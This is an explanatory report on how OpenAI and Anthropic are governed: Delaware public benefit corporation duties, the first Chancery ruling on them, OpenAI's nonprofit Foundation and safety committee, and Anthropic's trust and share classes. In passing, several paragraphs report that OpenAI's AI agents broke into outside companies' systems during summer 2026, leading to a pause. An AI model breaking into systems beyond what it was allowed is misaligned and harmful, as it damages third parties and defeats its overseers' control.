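The timing is weak evidence on its own. These companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any essay would appear close to one or the other, and Tech Trenches concedes it cannot prove anyone planned the dates. The pretraining delay in particular fits the theory badly. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the listing, among the risk factors, where it was more likely to put investors off than to attract them. Amodei wrote his essay about it eleven days after the shares started trading. A false statement in the prospectus would have exposed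 Anthropic to legal action, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe. They apparently thought the warnings were bad for business. In September Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to Insider.gr's Greek article *New alarm from Altman about artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, but a company that stoked fear to sell shares would not normally postpone the sale. OpenAI's August pause was also bad publicity, because the company had to explain that its models had attacked other companies.

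Pressure from employees may explain as much as publicity does, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers and have good reason to listen to them. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His comments attracted more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times.

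After the September essay, Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic's CEO wrote the same as the researcher who resigned* (2026) objected that Anthropic had promised to let outsiders watch it but had not promised to slow down on its own. The delay to pretraining partly answers that objection, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree. However, Anthropic can still end the delay whenever it is satisfied with its own progress.

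Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he expects to recognise that moment if it comes. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

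## What does a public benefit corporation legally owe the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their delays whenever they choose. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, which lets their directors put the public ahead of profit but gives outsiders almost no way to make them do so.

### The duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. The current rules, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, require directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and the stated public benefit. The rules do not rank these three or set a minimum weight for any of them.

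A board could favour profit nearly always, or safety nearly always, and still argue that it is balancing the two. The public benefit can also be vague. An Anthropic director could cite the wording of the company's charter to argue for a pause, or to argue that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

Directors have strong legal protection, called a safe harbour, when they strike this balance. A disinterested director who makes an informed decision has met their duties to the company and its shareholders, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision.

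Owning the company's shares does not by itself stop a director from being "disinterested", unless it would be a conflict of interest at an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in stock can therefore vote to release a risky model and usually keep the protection given to disinterested directors.

Even a director who falls outside the safe harbour is unlikely to pay damages. Delaware companies commonly have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a PBC director's failure to balance the required interests counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. A court could still order the company to change course, but the order might come too late to affect a model release.

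### Who can enforce it?

Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. A hospital that fears an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the hospital's interests. If the attack happens, the hospital may have a claim under other laws, such as negligence law, but that claim would not depend on Anthropic being a public benefit corporation.

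The PBC rules also don't make any public official responsible for enforcing the balance. OpenAI is a special case because its parent is a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general negotiated a commitment from OpenAI to put safety and security first (Delaware News, 2025).

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

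At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the $2 million of stock that shareholders need in order to sue is 24,097 shares. A single early employee might own that many, or 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. Without the rule for listed companies, they would need 2% of the company, or about $30 billion of stock at the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected. Anthropic's listing therefore made its directors much easier to sue. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders still need 2%.

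Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must usually also have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging, so a campaigner who reads about a reckless release cannot buy shares the next day and sue over it. Eligible shareholders may have little reason to sue, since they would pay for a lawsuit that mostly benefited other people.

They would also need evidence. At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement about how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain:

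- the board's objectives
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts about the results, based on those standards
- an assessment of the company's success

The board picks the objectives and the standards, so it can choose ones that are easy to meet. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. But Anthropic now has so many shareholders that it would struggle to keep the contents private.

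### The first court decision

In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The law firm Sidley analyzes the case in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026).

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds that owned about a quarter of its stock agreed to lend it roughly $28 million. In return, they could convert their loans into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three directors, with its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and then approved the deal. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the committee had not searched hard enough.

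Shareholders of an ordinary company could have relied on the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance shareholders' interests with others. They "can and must" weigh those other interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

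The court then applied the safe harbour and dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. The court read the phrase "ordinary, sound judgment" as ruling out only waste, in which a company receives essentially nothing for what it gives up, and MPower had received money it needed. The court left open whether judges should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly than its other decisions.

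The court's reasoning on whether the committee was informed could make it harder for safety campaigners to win similar cases. The shareholders had complained only about the price, and the court said they had to present facts suggesting that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Taken literally, this requirement would also defeat a shareholder who complained only that a board had ignored safety.

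The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted a better deal for themselves and were not trying to enforce a PBC's social mission, so the court did not have to consider such a complaint. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article written before the decision, knew of no reported attempt in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission. A higher court could still take a different view from the one in *Drakes Landing*.

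Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that boards which follow a proper process should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are not neutral, because they are partners at Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers helped design Anthropic's trust. However, the law firm Sidley also calls the safe harbour a powerful tool. Another firm, Akerman, advises boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Such a record would help a board that had considered the public carefully, but it could also help one that had done so only superficially.

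### A six-month delay at two companies

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation such as Alphabet or Meta can also spend heavily on safety. Weiss explains that they may consider other people's interests as a means of raising the company's long-term value. An unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation, so a board can reasonably believe that caution is profitable.

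Courts rarely question that belief. Under the business judgement rule, they defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the directors acted in bad faith or wasted the company's assets. Some scholars whom Weiss cites think this makes the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth practically unenforceable, except against directors who admit to putting something else first.

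Suppose delaying a model for six months would cost a company $5 billion in profit but remove a 1-in-200 chance of an accident. The accident would cost the company $600 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. These figures are invented.

On average, the delay saves the company $3 billion and everyone else $10 billion. Shareholders end up $2 billion worse off, while the world as a whole is $8 billion better off.

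| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| May the board delay because it thinks caution pays in the long run? | Yes | Yes |
| May it delay while admitting that shareholders will lose overall? | Probably not | Yes, after an informed and disinterested decision |
| Must it delay? | No | No |
| Whose interests must it consider? | The shareholders' | The shareholders', the affected people's and the public benefit |
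| Who can sue the directors over the delay? | Shareholders, who must overcome the business judgement rule | Shareholders with enough stock, who must overcome the safe harbour |
| Who can sue them for not delaying? | Shareholders, but only for harm to the company | Also shareholders with enough stock, for failing to balance |

The main difference, shown in the second row, may matter less than it seems. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100, the delay would save the company $6 billion on average, more than it costs. Nobody can measure such odds precisely, so a cautious board at Alphabet could honestly believe the odds are that high and wait.

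The PBC form matters more when a board accepts that a decision will hurt shareholders and wants to say so. An ordinary board could not safely invent a business reason, since Weiss warns that misleading investors about how it weighs safety against profit could be securities fraud. PBC directors can give the real reason, and the public can better judge a company's caution when the company is free to explain what it gave up.

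Suppose one buyer offers $100 billion in cash for an AI company and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $90 billion and would keep the team. Directors of an ordinary corporation who have decided to sell would normally have to take the higher offer. After *Drakes Landing*, PBC directors can take the lower one, though the decision doesn't require them to.

### How a company can drop the status

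xAI shows how quietly a company can stop being a benefit corporation. Elon Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 with a commitment to have a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that xAI had to publish a report on its public impact and undergo an outside assessment every year.

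xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records that CNBC found and that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The change attracted so little attention that Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, still described xAI as a benefit corporation a year later. They also reported that Musk was its only director, so no colleague on the board could have objected.

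Delaware has also made it easier for a company to leave public benefit status. The Delaware General Assembly's original 2013 act gave shareholders appraisal rights when a company made certain changes to its status, so they could ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and have the company buy them out. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that the law still had a section on special votes and appraisal rights that year.

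A public benefit corporation can drop that status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve. Shareholders can therefore vote to abolish a public benefit duty that might reduce their profits, though a company's charter can make this harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added protections.

### Is the form worth having?

Fan and Nguyen think the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have created conflicts of interest and instability. They would rather change corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI start-up's board. The requirement would cover companies that never volunteered for a public purpose, and no company could abandon it when it became inconvenient. But the committee's independence would depend on who chooses the directors. If a company's founder is its only director, the law would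 also have to specify who else joins the board.

Weiss is more sceptical of special structures in general. He argues that ordinary directors already have most of the freedom they need, and that an unusual structure may deter investors and talented staff. Anthropic's $81 billion listing is strong evidence that investors will tolerate such a structure, at least at a leading company. They might be less willing to accept one at a small start-up.

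Part of Weiss's argument also applies less to Anthropic now that it is publicly listed. He says venture capitalists almost never sue founders, because other founders would then avoid them. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the stock market doesn't have that worry, so the safe harbour matters more to Anthropic's directors now than when a few investors owned the company.

Weiss quotes critics of OpenAI's restructuring who called a PBC's duty to its public purpose "toothless in practice". He largely accepts this but replies that any company can create stronger controls by contract or in its charter, such as giving an outside body a veto over decisions that affect safety. He concedes that shareholders of an ordinary corporation might challenge such a veto because it could force the directors to sacrifice profit. That challenge would be much weaker at a PBC. The PBC form may therefore be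 more useful as a legal basis for other controls than on its own.

The balancing duty also concerns only how a company is run, and does not require it to give away any of its profits. A company can instead operate like any other business and donate its profits to a good cause, but its products may then harm the public even if its donations help.

OpenAI's old structure tried to combine the two ideas. It capped investors' profits and sent the excess to the nonprofit, partly to share the gains and also to make investors less eager to put profit before safety. Weiss uses a hypothetical example to show how the second aim can fail. Two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an equal chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or reducing it to $90 million. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor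 whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, and so has a financial reason to oppose it.

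## How far does its nonprofit parent constrain OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation can block the release of a model and replace any director of OpenAI's for-profit company, powers that outsiders lack over an ordinary public benefit corporation. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. Legal powers are also of little use if staff and investors refuse to accept their use, as an earlier board found in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and agreed to his return within days.

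### From nonprofit to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It had no shareholders and originally aimed to benefit society by publishing its findings and letting anyone use them royalty-free, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the money that large AI models require. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above that.

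Microsoft's first $1 billion could therefore return at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would have received anything above that. If the same cap applied to all $13 billion, the limit was $1.3 trillion. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that Microsoft's investment was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, which is about a tenth of that limit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had been extraordinarily successful.

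The 2019 structure also gave the nonprofit control of any AGI OpenAI built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it.

The nonprofit almost stopped operating as a charity and became mainly a board in charge of a company. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

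### The dismissal that failed

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, the investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the mission.

But OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave. Nearly all of the roughly 770 signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so it could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit. Some investors considered suing. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. NTD reported that Altman later returned to the board along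 with three new directors.

The board could remove Altman in 2023, but it could not make the staff work for anyone else. The directors gave almost no public explanation, and many employees owned shares whose value was at risk. A future board that stopped a dangerous release and published its evidence might keep much of the staff on its side, especially now that many AI employees have petitioned for a way to slow down.

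### The plan to end nonprofit control

The failed dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added pressure. The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps, and half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on similar changes.

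In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to agree to its restructuring plan, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a coalition of outside groups campaigning against the plan grew to more than 60 organisations.

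In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the result with what came before:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
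| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole company | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and has a veto on safety |
| Mission or profit? | Mission first | At best, a balance | Mission only on safety, otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
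| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through its other powers |

The critics called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

### What the Foundation can do now

The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out most of the Foundation's powers. A special class of shares gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry votes on directors. The Foundation has these powers as long as it keeps the special shares, which its board may decide to give up.

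Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a six-month delay that hurt shareholders but benefited the world as a whole, OpenAI's board would have to ignore the shareholders' loss, while the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count it against the delay.

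This rule removes one bad reason for taking a risk, but it does not set how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that an earlier release does that. Business Standard reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Delaware's attorney general still describes the mission as including safe development, which makes a reckless reading of the mission harder to defend.

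The rule also covers only safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes it for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. For example, OpenAI's directors could try to treat opposing a new safety law as an ordinary business decision.

The Foundation's strongest tool is its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee now has the right to approve the company's safety decisions, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

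A board resolution from September 2024 sets out the details of these powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the restructuring was completed. The California agreement quotes a passage covering both the development and the deployment of models, so the committee's authority appears to begin before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could, for instance, stop a training run.

Part-time directors would struggle to check the work of thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. The Foundation could arrange much of this itself. The company must give it reasonable access to research, models and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

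The attorneys general also made the company adopt OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

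### Nine directors on two boards

When the new structure took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. In September, Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, becoming its second director who isn't on the company's board. Both states had required a second such director within a year. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

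OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids fragmented governance and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who know the business can also spot problems that a separate board might miss.

However, the overlap between the two boards greatly weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors. If the company's board approved a reckless plan, the Foundation could replace its members, but nine of the eleven people voting on their removal would be those same directors. Kolter and Christiano could not outvote them. The attorneys general also cannot easily tell whether a director who considered profit did so as a member of the company's board, where this is often allowed, or of the Foundation's, where the mission comes first. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the difference, which the company's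 compliance chief helps provide.

Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee more than it changes the balance on the board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since tested frontier models for the American government. He still advises the government, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and model evaluations in that role.

### What did the committee do in 2026?

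The committee had the final say on releasing GPT-6 Astra. By mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents, according to Syzov, and OpenAI had not answered a reporter's question about Kolter's view of its approach to safety.

The public does not know whether the committee asked for the training pauses or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, an employee, gave the explanation for shelving the model.

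In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was at least an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's view that the nonprofit lacks real control.

A veto can also constrain the company without being used, because managers who expect the committee to reject a model may hold it back themselves. Outsiders would see only a management decision, so they could not distinguish this from a committee that approves everything. The company must publish a report every year on its progress toward the mission, and it could largely resolve this uncertainty by stating there how often the committee had demanded changes.

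### Did the public get a fair price?

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. By the end of the year, the Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the new valuation lifted the Foundation's stake to over $180 billion. That is about 21% of the company, an estimate based on OpenAI's rounded figure. The Foundation's share has therefore shrunk by roughly a fifth since October 2025, although the stake is worth almost 40% more.

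The Foundation does not need a particular percentage to appoint directors, but a smaller stake makes it easier for the other shareholders to dismiss one against its wishes. Doing so required about 90% of the remaining shares when the Foundation held 26%, and requires about 84% when it holds 21%.

An example with invented figures shows what the nonprofit gained and lost when it gave up the profits above the caps. Suppose investors had put in $50 billion under the old rules, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, or $5 trillion. The nonprofit owned 2% and would also receive everything above the caps.

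| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share, old rules | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit up to about $6.8 trillion and worse above that. Critics care most about the last row, since the nonprofit was founded to ensure that everyone benefits if AGI creates that much wealth. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

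OpenAI replies that the Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that would require a valuation of at least $5 trillion. The warrant would therefore pay out in the kind of future where the caps would have mattered. But when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal, OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring or the exact terms of the old caps, so outsiders could not tell how much of the lost claim the warrant replaces.

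Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, which could affect the committee's decisions about releases. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive, because it has more to give away when the company grows faster. The directors do not personally receive that money, but they may still want their charity to have more.

### The postponed share sale

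In July, Dina interpreted OpenAI's appointment of two banking CEOs to its board as preparation for a stock-market listing, possibly in 2027 (*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). In September, Altman told Fortune that it would be an unwise moment to go public, given everything happening with safety, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega (*The head of OpenAI did not deny that AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

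Safety was probably not the only reason. Sega adds that The New York Times reported in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI did not intend to list in 2026. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI's leaders decided this after the listing of SpaceX, whose shares rose sharply on the first day and later fell below the offer price.

OpenAI has a financial reason to hurry, however. Amazon promised $50 billion in the 2026 funding round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law.

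A stock market listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's special shares, but it would bring in many new shareholders who bought the stock for profit. They could sue over the balancing duty more easily than current shareholders can. If they complained that the board had put safety before profit, OpenAI could answer that its charter required the board to do so.

### Who can hold the Foundation to its duty?

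Elon Musk, who helped to fund OpenAI in its early years, sued the company, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission in pursuit of profit. In March 2026 the case was heading for trial in California, WTOP News reported. California's agreement with OpenAI binds only the state and the company, so it did not settle Musk's case. Musk also controls a competitor, xAI, so he would gain from a ruling that weakened OpenAI, whatever the merits of his complaint.

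The two attorneys general have no such commercial interest. They can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, for example by letting the committee approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Under the December 2024 proposal, they would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a plan. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. A court in San Francisco decides any disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

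If the Foundation decided to give up control, California would have three weeks' notice to persuade it otherwise or prepare a lawsuit, but the notice would not give the state a veto. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but she and her Californian counterpart hold elected offices, and their successors may be less willing to sue.

Either state would also find it much easier to prove that OpenAI had broken a definite rule, such as the requirement to publish an annual report, than that the committee had misjudged a model. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision. This would make it harder to invent a safety argument afterwards, but a committee that honestly believed a dangerous model was safe would still have met its legal duty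 if it had examined the evidence carefully.

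## Who controls Anthropic, and can its trust hold it to its purpose?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders share control of the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the other three directors. The trust's four directors can therefore outvote the other three, but the founders may be able to abolish the trust.

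### The trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of filing. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many.

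This keeps the founders and shareholders from packing the trust with allies, but it also means no outsider can vote to remove a trustee who never challenges the company.

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets the trust elect and remove certain directors but pays no profits and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board by September 2027, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. The number of directors the trust can elect grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to fill four of the seven seats. In April Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

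That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust had not replaced him by early October. His departure left the board with three directors from the trust and three others. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust left itself in this position for at least four months, during a summer when AI agents were breaking into outside systems.

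The trust also needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so it can fill only three entirely on its own.

The trustees do not run the company or set its strategy. According to NDTV Profit, they also cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic's safety framework gives them a few other powers, such as demanding an outside review of a risk report. But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they have no general veto over releases.

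The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a warning is useful only if the trust's directors act on it.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only one of them, Class A, was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

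| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

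A company called Founder LLC owns the only Class F share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Any four founders can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, can do so alone. The share keeps that percentage however much new stock Anthropic issues.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A split among the founders would leave the decision to the other investors.

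Each founder's stake was worth about $23 billion after the first day of trading, according to *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026). The company was worth $1.75 trillion, so the seven founders together own about 9% of it, but they have more than half of the general vote.

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. Under that draft, the trust would have elected most of the board, and no group of shareholders would have had a guaranteed majority. The founder share appeared in a later draft, with no expiry date.

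### The November share sale

Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The lack of control evidently did not deter them.

Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock, which carries no general vote, in a private sale. But Zinner points out that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. For example, the contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used these rights to pressure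 Anthropic.

### If investors want faster releases

If most public shareholders thought Anthropic was too cautious, they still could not elect directors who would release models faster. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a director election "regardless of how they vote". If four founders disagree with the investors, the founders win. Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the stock, cannot vote. Even if investors won all three seats open to them, the trust's four directors could outvote those three.

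A lawsuit would not help them much, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision to put safety before profit.

Investors can still sell their shares. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, expects the share price to react to costly safety decisions and investors to exert some pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Anthropic's employees feel a fall in the price most. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each on average, so they have their own reason to worry about what a long delay might cost.

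Anthropic's bills create pressure too. It has promised to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September. In the short run, the listing made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious, since it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to pay that first year's bills even if it sold nothing to customers. To pay the rest, it would need many more years of rising revenue.

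### If the trust wants a halt and the founders oppose it

Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is too dangerous to use, while all seven founders want to carry on. The trustees cannot order a halt, so they need their four directors to vote for one. If all four do, they win four to three. If one hesitates, the trust can remove that director and elect another, though one of the seats requires extra approval. A majority of the board could also replace Amodei as chief executive.

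The founders' 50.1% is no use to them in this fight, because it does not count in the election of the trust's directors.

Once elected, however, the four directors owe their duties to the company rather than the trust, including a public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests. If a director honestly believed that the trustees were wrong about the model, the trust would have to find a replacement who agreed with it, was qualified to sit on the board of one of the world's largest companies, and was willing to join during a public fight.

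Like Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, the founders would also have the advantage that much of the staff might refuse to work for anyone else. A board that had stopped a dangerous model would still need people to secure and study it, so the founders could prevail even if the trust won the vote.

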